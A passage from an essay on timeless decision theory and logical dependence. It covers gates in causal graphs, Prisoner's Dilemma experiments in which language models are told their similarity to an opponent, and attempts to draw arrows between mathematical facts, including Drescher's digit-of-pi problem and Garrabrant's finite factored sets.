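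coin   = cooperate or defect, probability 1/2 each
A      = output
B      = output if gate is "same", otherwise coin
```

If A sets the output to "cooperate", B cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If A sets it to "defect", B cooperates only when the gate is "different" and the coin comes up "cooperate", which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The values are again 1.6 and 1.4, and the moves match 80% of the time. Yudkowsky also uses a gating variable to represent an imperfect predictor.

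This graph gives a better reason to cooperate than an arrow drawn outwards from A. When the gate is "same", B runs the same computation as A and can use the same graph, so the two agents no longer need arrows in opposite directions. When the gate is "different", B tosses a coin, so it doesn't need a graph.

The threshold of one half for scrambled code also follows from the graph. Let *g* be the chance that B runs the same computation as A, and let *p* be the chance that B cooperates if it doesn't. Cooperating is worth 2*g* + 2*p*(1 − *g*), and defecting is worth *g* + (1 + 2*p*)(1 − *g*). The difference is 2*g* − 1, so A should cooperate if *g* is above one half, whatever *p* is. With a fair coin, a *g* of one half gives a matching rate of 75%, the same threshold as before.

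A long record can rule out some gates. If the gate were fixed for each opponent, B would match A either in every game or in about half of them, and a few games would usually show which. The two engineers' programs have matched in 80% of thousands of games, so a gate between them would have to vary from game to game. That could happen if both programs contained the same standard routine and B used it only in some games. The engineers could check this by reading the code.

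If A and B shared no routine, and B worked through every game slightly differently from A, the gate would not represent anything real. The programs would never run the same computation, and the 60% figure would only restate the 80% matching rate. The arithmetic would be the same, but A would no longer have a reason to draw the arrow.

Altair's graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma extends the idea of a gate to several algorithms. The agent draws arrows from a node for TDT to its own decision and to the opponent's, since the opponent may also follow TDT. It adds a node for each other algorithm the opponent might be running. The agent predicts the opponent's move from what each algorithm would do and how likely the opponent is to be running it. Altair also merges the other algorithms into a single node called "Not TDT". If the opponent has a 60% chance of following TDT, and "Not TDT" is equally likely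 to cooperate or defect, this merged graph is the same as the graph with the coin.

Altair considers it reasonable in many cases to assign a probability above one half to the opponent cooperating if the agent does. With the payoffs used here, that isn't enough to make cooperating the better choice. If the moves match 60% of the time, whether the agent cooperates or defects, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8. Altair claims more firmly that a TDT agent cooperates when the moves are almost certain to match, and defects when it has no reason to think that the opponent reasons as it does.

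The node called "Not TDT" does not represent how similar an opponent's algorithm is to TDT. Suppose the agent knows that its opponent follows functional decision theory, which recommends the same move as TDT in this game for nearly the same reasons. Because the opponent's algorithm is not TDT, and the graph has no arrow from the TDT node to "Not TDT", the agent treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own and defects. Adding an arrow would help only if someone could determine its direction and strength. Altair's list of open problems includes a method for inferring when nodes represent "the same or similar types of calculations", and which probabilities should then connect them.

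### Language models that are told how similar they are

Language models are real examples of agents that are similar but not identical, because companies train different models on overlapping data. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own. They explained this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same problem, and said that the other agent had the same information. The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and at each step every model gave ten answers, each a probability of cooperating.

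When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they gave a similarity percentage, six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed its moves throughout. Ten answers per level give only rough rates, and most of these models were relatively cheap to run, so stronger ones may behave differently.

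The models' written reasoning reflects several of the graphs above. In one run at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku treated this figure as the probability that the other player would reach the same conclusion, calculated expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. In another run, also at 80%, it reasoned that both players would see that defection dominates, and defected. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it could not control.

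Models that did expect their choice to go with the other player's still had to decide what happens when the two differ. Most often they assumed that the other player then follows an independent strategy, usually defection. A few assumed that it makes the opposite move. The difference matters, as the gain from cooperating shows:

| Meaning of "*s* similar" | Gain from cooperating | At 60% | At 80% | Cooperate above |
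|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice with probability *s*, otherwise an independent one | 2*s* − 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Same choice with probability *s*, otherwise the opposite | 4*s* − 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| A correlation that the agent's choice does not affect | −1 | −1 | −1 | never |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 both worked out the 50% threshold. Gemini cooperated at 60%, and Qwen defected at 40%. When the researchers let Gemini reason for longer, it switched abruptly at about 50%. An earlier prompt had said only that the model was some percentage similar to its opponent. The models interpreted this in at least three ways: a vague resemblance, a chance that their answers were correlated, or a chance that both answers came from the same distribution. Some models were still sensitive to presentation with the final wording. When the researchers stated the same facts as a percentage of difference,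 Gemma 4 cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku always defected.

Kundu and colleagues turn the 50% reading into a formal model in which *b* is the probability that, if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. Starting from mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperating expects 2*b* instead of 1. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defecting expects 3 − 2*b* instead of 2. Only mutual cooperation is stable when *b* is above one half, and only mutual defection is stable when *b* is below it. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and the reward for lone defection from 3 to 6, the predicted threshold fell to 20%, and several of the models they tested began to cooperate at much lower levels of similarity.

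This is good evidence about how the models reason. But *b* is defined as the chance that the other player follows a change, so using the formula already assumes an arrow from one player's choice to the other's. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a causal decision theorist who sees only a correlation will defect at any level of similarity.

### What a similarity score measures

The first experiments used made-up percentages. To get real ones, Kundu and colleagues asked the models questions from existing tests of knowledge, morality, personality and decision theory, and compared their answers. For most of the tests, the score was the percentage of questions on which two models gave the same answer. This score is not an estimate of *b*, because models answering two-option questions at random would agree about half the time. On such questions, an agreement rate of 80% corresponds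 to a 60% chance of sharing a computation and a 40% chance of answering independently at random. The researchers told the models what agreement rate to expect from random answers, but the models still had to work out what the score implied about the game.

The models behaved much the same whichever test the score supposedly came from. In one condition, the researchers explained that the score came from two sequences of random coin tosses, which an external process had assigned to the agents regardless of what they did. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as this score rose. The score had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemma, but when it was 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

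The choice of test did matter when the models played with their real similarity scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models agreed so rarely that they defected almost every time and earned an average of 1.02. Tests of moral judgement and personality gave higher similarity scores, and the models earned averages of 1.73 and 1.71. The researchers also let the models rate their own similarity to others by reading the others' answers and reasoning. With those ratings, the average for Humanity's Last Exam was 1.62, although the models' answers agreed no more than before. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls this kind of cooperation poorly grounded and adds that the models tend to overestimate their similarity.

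A perfect measure of matching would still not be enough, because agents can share a computation and yet rarely match. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose two instances of one model receive the same prompt, and each decides to cooperate with probability 0.7 and draws its move separately. Their moves match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, well under the 75% threshold. But what they share is the probability itself. If their common computation returns a probability *p*, each can expect

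2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*,

so it should return 1, and both will then cooperate every time. With *p* at one half, the record would show no correlation whatever between the moves, and the advice would be the same. The low matching rate comes from the random draws, which disappear once both cooperate for certain. A record of moves can therefore understate what two agents have in common, just as it can overstate what one agent's choice settles about the other's.

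### Why the experiments cannot choose between the graphs

Cooperating models earn more than defecting ones, but this doesn't support the arrow from one player's computation to the other's, because every graph above predicts it. Two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each, whatever made their moves match. A single agent needs to know what would happen if its own computation returned something else, and comparing earnings doesn't show that.

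*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan ahead. The agents had to infer how similar they were to their opponents, either from their past games with each other or from separate games against the same opponents. Meulemans and colleagues explain the cooperation with their earlier theory, in which an agent conditions on its own choice. In the 80% example, such an agent would calculate 1.6 and 1.4 on all the graphs, so its success is not evidence for any one graph over the others.

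The experiments with similarity scores have the same problem as inviting isolated twins to cooperate. The researchers show both players the same score, so raising it influences each of them directly. If the players saw different scores, their inputs would differ, and so would their computations.

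## Building a graph among logical facts

A record of past games cannot show which way the arrow between two related programs should run. But a program's output is a mathematical fact, so one might hope to find the direction by working out which mathematical facts depend on which. This requires a graph with arrows between mathematical facts, whereas in the usual TDT diagram the agent's output has no parents and influences only physical events.

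*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists what the theory could not yet represent in 2009. Yudkowsky had no general way to draw a computation that depends on another, such as a program that multiplies 678 by 987 and then subtracts a tenth. He also could not draw computations whose correlation is uncertain, like the two engineers' programs, or a computation that reasons about another without simulating it exactly, as when a predictor proves from an agent's code that the agent will take one box. He still thought TDT improved on causal decision theory, whose defenders usually take the probabilities of counterfactuals as given.

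Some of these graphs are easy to draw. Suppose an agent's deliberation includes testing whether a certain 200-digit number is prime, and the agent is more inclined to cooperate if it is. A machine elsewhere tests the same number and prints the result.

```
prime    = whether the number is prime
output   = f(prime, the agent's other reasons)
printout = prime
```

Setting the output to "cooperate" cuts the arrow from "prime" and leaves the printout unchanged. An agent that conditioned on cooperating would conclude that the number was more likely to be prime, and might cooperate because it had bet on the printout. This is the gum problem with a mathematical fact in place of the gene. We can draw the arrows here because the agent's code calls the test. If the dependence doesn't appear in any code, the obvious place to look is in proofs.

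### Why proofs do not supply the arrows

A proof resembles a causal graph. Axioms lead to lemmas and lemmas to theorems, so we could draw an arrow for each step. However, the uncertainty in the sprinkler graph comes from the *u* terms, and a proof has none. The axioms determine everything derived from them, and the modeller already accepts the axioms, so every theorem would have a probability of 1. For example, the product of 678 and 987 would have the two numbers and the rules of multiplication as its parents. The modeller knows all of these but is still unsure of the product, because calculating it takes time. We could add a *u* term for each step that the modeller has not carried out, but the Markov condition would require these terms to be independent, and unfinished calculations often share steps.

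Implication also does not determine which way an arrow points. In the discussion of Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Yudkowsky contrasts implication with an earthquake that sets off a burglar alarm. We can infer either event from the other, but the earthquake causes the alarm and not the reverse. Logic has no such asymmetry, since "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P". For example, if a number is divisible by 6, it must be even, and if it is odd, it cannot be divisible by 6. In a causal graph, by contrast, intervening on a variable never changes its parents.

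Two statements that imply each other are true or false together, so it is natural to merge them into one node, as TDT does with the outputs of identical twins. The same applies to longer loops of implications. But given the axioms, every theorem implies every other. Merging all equivalent statements would therefore leave one node for everything true and another for everything false, and an agent that set its output to the wrong value would change truth values throughout arithmetic. To avoid this, the reasoner must merge only statements it has found to be equivalent.

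Even then, different proofs of the same fact suggest different graphs. *A brief introduction to mathematics with one example many times* (2025) uses the story of Gauss adding the numbers from 1 to 100 to show how deduction can replace laborious work. The laborious method goes through the partial sums 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. A well-known shortcut pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. One node for the total is enough if an agent and its predictor differ only in which method they use. But something else may depend on an intermediate step, such as the sum of the first 50 numbers, which is 1,275. If we set that sum to 1,276, the total becomes 5,051 on a graph of the laborious method but stays at 5,050 on a graph of the shortcut, which doesn't use the partial sum. A graph with both sets of arrows would need a rule for what the total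 is when the two methods disagree.

New proofs can also force the modeller to redraw the graph. Until the 1980s, mathematicians had little reason to connect the Taniyama conjecture with Fermat's Last Theorem. Then Gerhard Frey suggested a link, and Ken Ribet proved that the conjecture implies the theorem. A graph of mathematicians' beliefs would have needed an arrow between the two only after this work. Ordinary evidence also makes people redraw causal graphs, but it does so by correcting a mistake about the world, whereas the earlier graph of mathematicians' beliefs described their uncertainty accurately. An agent that relied on such a graph could reverse its decision because somebody had proved a lemma, even though the players and payoffs had not changed.

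### Borrowing an order from a proof or a program

A modeller could take the arrows from one particular proof instead of using a single graph for all of mathematics. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) does this to define what counts as an explanation in mathematics. One example is why 4,373 is the sum of two squares. We could point out that it equals 62² + 23². Or we could use Fermat's theorem that an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. 4,373 is prime, and it equals 4 × 1,093 + 1.

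Halpern represents such reasoning with loop-free causal models whose equations encode the steps of a proof. A person may be uncertain which of several models is right, including impossible ones in which 4,373 is not prime. This addresses the problem that everyone who accepts the axioms ought to be certain of every theorem. It also lets Halpern measure how much better one explanation is than another for someone with given beliefs.

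Interventions on these models are well defined, but their results depend on which proofs the modeller includes. If the model contains only the proof from Fermat's theorem, setting "4,373 is prime" to false removes the support for the conclusion that 4,373 is the sum of two squares. If the model also contains the direct check, the conclusion survives, just as a bottle still breaks without Suzy's rock if Billy has thrown one too. Halpern can accept this dependence on the modeller's choice, because what explains a fact to somebody depends on what that person already knows. But an agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know whether its twin's output depends on its own, and it should not be able to settle that by choosing which proof to write down.

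The direction of an arrow can also vary. Another of Halpern's examples explains why a polynomial equals zero at 2 by pointing out that *x* − 2 is one of its factors. For a shorter polynomial, *x*² − 5*x* + 6, factoring it into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) proves that it is zero at 2, but calculating that 4 − 10 + 6 = 0 also proves that *x* − 2 is a factor. Both proofs are sound, and they put the arrow in opposite directions.

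Perhaps one fact seems to come first because of how people search for proofs. In *Explaining Necessary Truths*, DeDeo and Kardes argue that explanations of mathematical facts emerge together with the simplifying steps people discover while searching. Where there are no such steps, people fall back on mistakes, which, once corrected, can serve as a "fictitious, but explanatory" way for things to have been otherwise. Somebody who had swapped two digits, for instance, might think of 669,168 as the answer that 678 × 987 would have had without the correction. This may well describe how people imagine a different answer, but it would not help TDT, because a slip happens in one run of a calculation. An agent that imagined its other option as a slip would expect its twin's choice to stay the same.

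Some steps of a running program come before others, and *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) uses this order to define interventions inside a computation. For example, we can hold a variable at zero for any finite stretch of the run and see what follows. In the program that multiplies 678 by 987 and deducts a tenth, forcing a different product changes the final figure, so the deduction depends on the multiplication in an exact sense. But the intervention affects only one run on one machine, like forcing the display of the calculator in Mongolia, and a second copy of the program would be unaffected. The paper leaves other kinds of intervention on computations to future work.

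*CAMA* (2025) describes a system that helps language models solve problems by giving them a "Mathematical Causal Graph" with no loops. The graph's nodes are pieces of knowledge, such as how to find the area of a circle, and the graph does not represent dependence between facts. These nodes have no truth values for an agent to set, so the graph does not show what would follow if the agent's output were different.

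### Drescher's digit of π

When Drescher asked Yudkowsky for an account of dependence, Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on the agent's computation C if supposing various outputs for C lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher's post shows that under this definition an agent can seem to control a digit of π.

The example uses two transparent boxes, a small one with $1,000 and a big one that may hold $1,000,000. An infallible predictor works out whether the agent would take only the big box on seeing the million in it (proposition D). The predictor also picks a position very far along in the digits of π, tells the agent the position, and works out whether the digit there is zero (proposition E). The agent cannot do that calculation and gives E a probability of 1/10. The predictor puts the million in the big box if exactly one of D and E is true. The agent sees the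 million. It also badly wants the digit to be zero, which is worth $1 billion to it in Dai's version.

The agent can now infer that exactly one of D and E is true. If it takes only the big box, D is true and the digit is not zero. If it takes both boxes, D is false and the digit is zero. The digit depends on the agent's output by Yudkowsky's definition, so a TDT agent treats its choice as also setting the digit and takes both boxes to get the $1 billion, even though nobody can choose a digit of π.

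One reader was willing to accept this result because everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes does get a zero. Drescher answers by imagining many agents, each with a different position in π. About a tenth of them get a zero whatever their disposition, so their disposition affects only how much money they get. The table assumes that an agent who finds the big box empty takes the $1,000.

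| Disposition on seeing the million | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the big box | Big box empty, $1,000 | Big box full, $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | Big box full, $1,001,000 | Big box empty, $1,000 | $101,000 |

The $1 billion adds $100 million to the expected value of either disposition. An agent that takes both boxes mistakes evidence about a fixed fact for control over it, as an EDT agent does in the chewing gum problem.

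One of the two repairs Yudkowsky suggested for the theory was to construct a full graph of which mathematical facts make others true. The fact that exactly one of D and E holds would then lie downstream of D and E, so changing D would change it and leave E alone. He admitted that this was not "quite nailed down", since all three facts are equally fixed. Other readers doubted that anyone could draw such a graph, and one expected it to be infinite and full of loops, with no satisfactory definition of an intervention. Drescher added that a device that could trace mathematical consequences could simply report whether taking one box leads to a million dollars. The agent would then not need the rest of TDT, a point Dai also made.

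The repair that Yudkowsky preferred was to separate what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what it learns by observation. The agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true only because it has looked into a box, so the graph should include the box:

```
D   = whether the agent's computation returns "one box"
E   = whether the digit is zero
box = full if exactly one of D and E is true
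```

Setting D to false now changes the box but not E. In general, the agent would keep its mathematical knowledge in one place, where inferences can run in both directions, and draw causal arrows from there to physical events.

Drescher doubted that mathematical and observational knowledge are distinct. If a computer proves a conjecture and displays the result, it is unclear whether the person who reads it has learned the result by mathematics or by observation. The predictor might also describe the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, and report a proof that together they lead to a million dollars in the box. An agent with its eyes shut could then make the same bad inference from a mathematical fact.

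In reply, Yudkowsky proposed that the agent's graph should reflect how it learned of the correlation. If someone has already run the agent's computation and used the result, anything the agent learns from that person goes downstream of the result, connected by physical arrows. Suppose a trustworthy informant tells you that you and player X will make the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the informant might have simulated you, seen that you defect and noticed the match. This does not show that X would cooperate if you did. If you can instead see from X's code that its output must match yours, before anyone has computed either one, you can treat the two outputs as one node.

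The rule draws the right distinction here, and it prevents an agent from seeming to control the price of fish whenever someone announces that exactly one of "you will cooperate" and "fish is expensive" is true. Yudkowsky thought the rule looked "a bit ad-hoc" and hoped it would turn out to be a special case of something more elegant. The rule also does not determine which way to draw the arrow between the two engineers' programs, because their record comes from earlier games and nobody has computed either program's output in the new one.

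A stricter rule would forbid agents from using a physical observation to infer one mathematical fact from another. One reader proposed this rule, and another found a game in which it does badly. The agent picks a number from 0 to 2, and a perfect predictor foresees the pick. A hidden calculation produces a number E, also from 0 to 2. A screen shows the remainder when E minus the predicted pick is divided by 3. The prize is 1, 10 or 100 if E plus the pick, divided by 3, leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively.

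An agent that learns nothing about E from the screen wins 37 on average. But suppose its policy is to pick one more than the number on the screen, or 0 if the screen shows 2. If E is 1, the screen shows 0, the agent picks 1 and the sum is 2, so it wins 100. It also wins 100 if E is 0 or 2. The agent does not control E, but the screen and its own pick together are evidence about E, and it should use that evidence. A good rule therefore has to let an agent learn about mathematical facts from its own choices without treating those facts as consequences of the choices.

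Dai answered Drescher's problem by having the agent choose a policy before looking into the box. At that stage the agent has no reason to connect its output with the digit, and comparing the rows of the table leads it to take one box. The arithmetic is right, but Drescher asked where Dai's description of the problem came from. Dai had written the world as a program that calls the agent's function, S, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Someone could equally write a program in which the predictor calls a separate function, S1, that happens to return the same answers. Both programs describe the same physical events. They differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else, and under the second program the agent should take both boxes.

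Dai replied that a real AI would consider every possible world program and use its memories and observations to work out which ones call it. Another reader thought that a problem with two such translations was underspecified. Drescher responded, rightly it seems, that the physical set-up is fully specified and that a decision theory should work out the consequences of each option. By writing S twice, Dai had already assumed the dependence that a logical arrow is supposed to represent.

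### Who decides first

When agents reason about each other, even the order of their decisions becomes unclear. Dai proposed a game against TDT programs that can read your program's code, in which you earn 6 by submitting a CDT program but only 5 by submitting a TDT program.

This assumes that the TDT programs cooperate even when a CDT program exploits them. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if they defected whenever somebody submitted a CDT program. You would then get 1, for mutual defection, if you submitted a CDT program and 5 if you submitted a TDT program, so you would submit a TDT program. This outcome and the one where the programs are exploited are both stable. An arrow from your decision to theirs leads to exploitation, because the programs treat your submission as given and respond to it. An arrow from their decision to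 yours leads to the other outcome, because you treat their policy as given, but a causal graph cannot contain both arrows.

Dai concluded that the theory needs a logical order of decisions, because their order in time doesn't help, and suggested deriving it from which agent can simulate the other. If A can simulate B but not vice versa, B comes first in the logical order. B can treat A's decision as a response to its own, while A has to take B's decision as given.

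Yudkowsky objected that Dai's rule would put cleverer agents at a disadvantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. Going first is an advantage here, so under Dai's rule the driver with less computing power would win. Yudkowsky held that more computing power should never harm a rational agent, because the agent can always choose not to use it. He also doubted that there was any fixed order, since both drivers want to go first.

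Other readers pointed out that going second is better in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. Yudkowsky suggested that a player could still go first there by adopting a conditional strategy, such as playing rock if the opponent plays scissors. Dai then imagined an opponent whose move depends on an enormous number of digits of π, which only the opponent can calculate. The conditional strategy is useless against such an opponent, so the ability to simulate seems to matter in this game. Neither found a rule that covers both games.

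Yudkowsky also considered a player that is just a piece of cardboard marked "Defect". It seems to go first, because no one else's reasoning can change it. But if somebody put the cardboard there because they expected TDT agents to cooperate anyway, that person was responding to the agents, and the agents can take this into account. In another reader's example, a random mutation causes a child in a population of TDT agents to follow CDT from birth. The child defects against neighbours who cannot tell who they are playing, and does better than they do. This child really does go first, because the mutation did not result from reasoning about the neighbours. The order therefore depends on how the players' programs came to be there as well as on the programs themselves. Yudkowsky concluded that the key issue was the theory's incomplete treatment of logical order.

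Some cases do not seem to have an order. Slepnev's programs cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. When two of them meet, each cooperates because it can prove that the other will, so a single arrow in either direction would leave out half of the explanation.

### Order from independence

Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind logical induction, has tried to remove such loops by changing how causal models represent order. In his view, part of the problem is that Pearl's graphs work badly when one variable is a coarse description of another. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor needs to know only whether the agent will take one box, not every movement of the agent's hand. We might say that the coarse fact comes before the filling of the box and the detailed act comes after it. But the coarse fact is a function of the detailed act, so in an ordinary graph the arrow would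 run from the detailed act to the coarse fact.

Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, identify a more general problem with variables that are exact functions of each other. We normally want a causal graph to satisfy the Markov condition and to be "faithful", meaning that every independence in the probabilities follows from the missing arrows. When some variables determine others exactly, generally no graph meets both conditions.

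Suppose, for example, that neither of the two calculators can fail. The graph with arrows from the product to each display correctly implies that the displays are independent once we know the product. The product and the display on Neptune are also independent once we know the display in Mongolia, because we then know both, but no missing arrow in the graph implies this. A chain from the Mongolian display to the product to the Neptunian display fits the probabilities just as well, although it absurdly implies that tampering with the Mongolian display would change the product.

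*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) develops Garrabrant's alternative for finite cases. This approach describes each world in a set of possible worlds by several independent factors, as a row and a column together specify a square on a chessboard. The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history, and two variables are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factor. In one of Pearl's graphs, coming before another variable corresponds to having a path along the arrows to it, and orthogonality corresponds to having no common ancestor.

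These definitions give the calculators a sensible order if we allow for faults. The factors are then the product, a possible fault in the calculator in Mongolia, and a possible fault in the one on Neptune. The history of the product is just the product, while the history of each display also includes the fault in its own machine, so the product comes before both displays. A coarse description also never comes after a more detailed one, because whatever determines the details also determines the summary. Whether the agent takes one box can therefore come before exactly how it does so, as Newcomb's problem seems to require.

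The main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. We can therefore sometimes infer this order from independence, even with only two programs.

Suppose that program A cooperates in 70% of games, and that program B makes the same move as A 80% of the time, whichever move A makes. B then cooperates in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of games. The moves match in 0.56/0.62, or about 90%, of the games where B cooperates, and in 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, of the games where B defects. Whether the moves match is therefore independent of A's move but not of B's. Assume that this independence is not a coincidence, so that A's move and the matching have no factor in common. Anyone who knows B's move and whether the moves match can work out A's move, so every factor in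 the history of A's move must belong to the history of B's move or of the matching. None belongs to the history of the matching, so all of them belong to the history of B's move, which means that A's move comes before B's.

An ordinary graph with two nodes cannot provide this, since an arrow in either direction would fit the same record. But the approach fails for the two engineers' programs. Each cooperates in half of its games, so whether their moves match is independent of A's move and also of B's. The definitions do not allow both independences to be structural, and nothing in the record indicates which one is the coincidence.

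Even where the method finds an order of this kind, that order would not be enough for TDT. It shows that fewer factors go into A's move than into B's. The record comes from many games, each with its own computation, and a given computation returns the same output in every world. To treat that output as a factor, somebody has to choose which impossible worlds to include, in which the computation returns something else. For isolated twins, one could include only worlds in which their outputs match, so that a single factor settles both moves. Or one could add worlds in which the outputs differ, and give each twin its own factor. An agent that changes one factor and leaves the rest alone would cooperate with its twin in the first model and defect in the second. The 2021 paper leaves for future work the application to agents that are part of the world they reason about.
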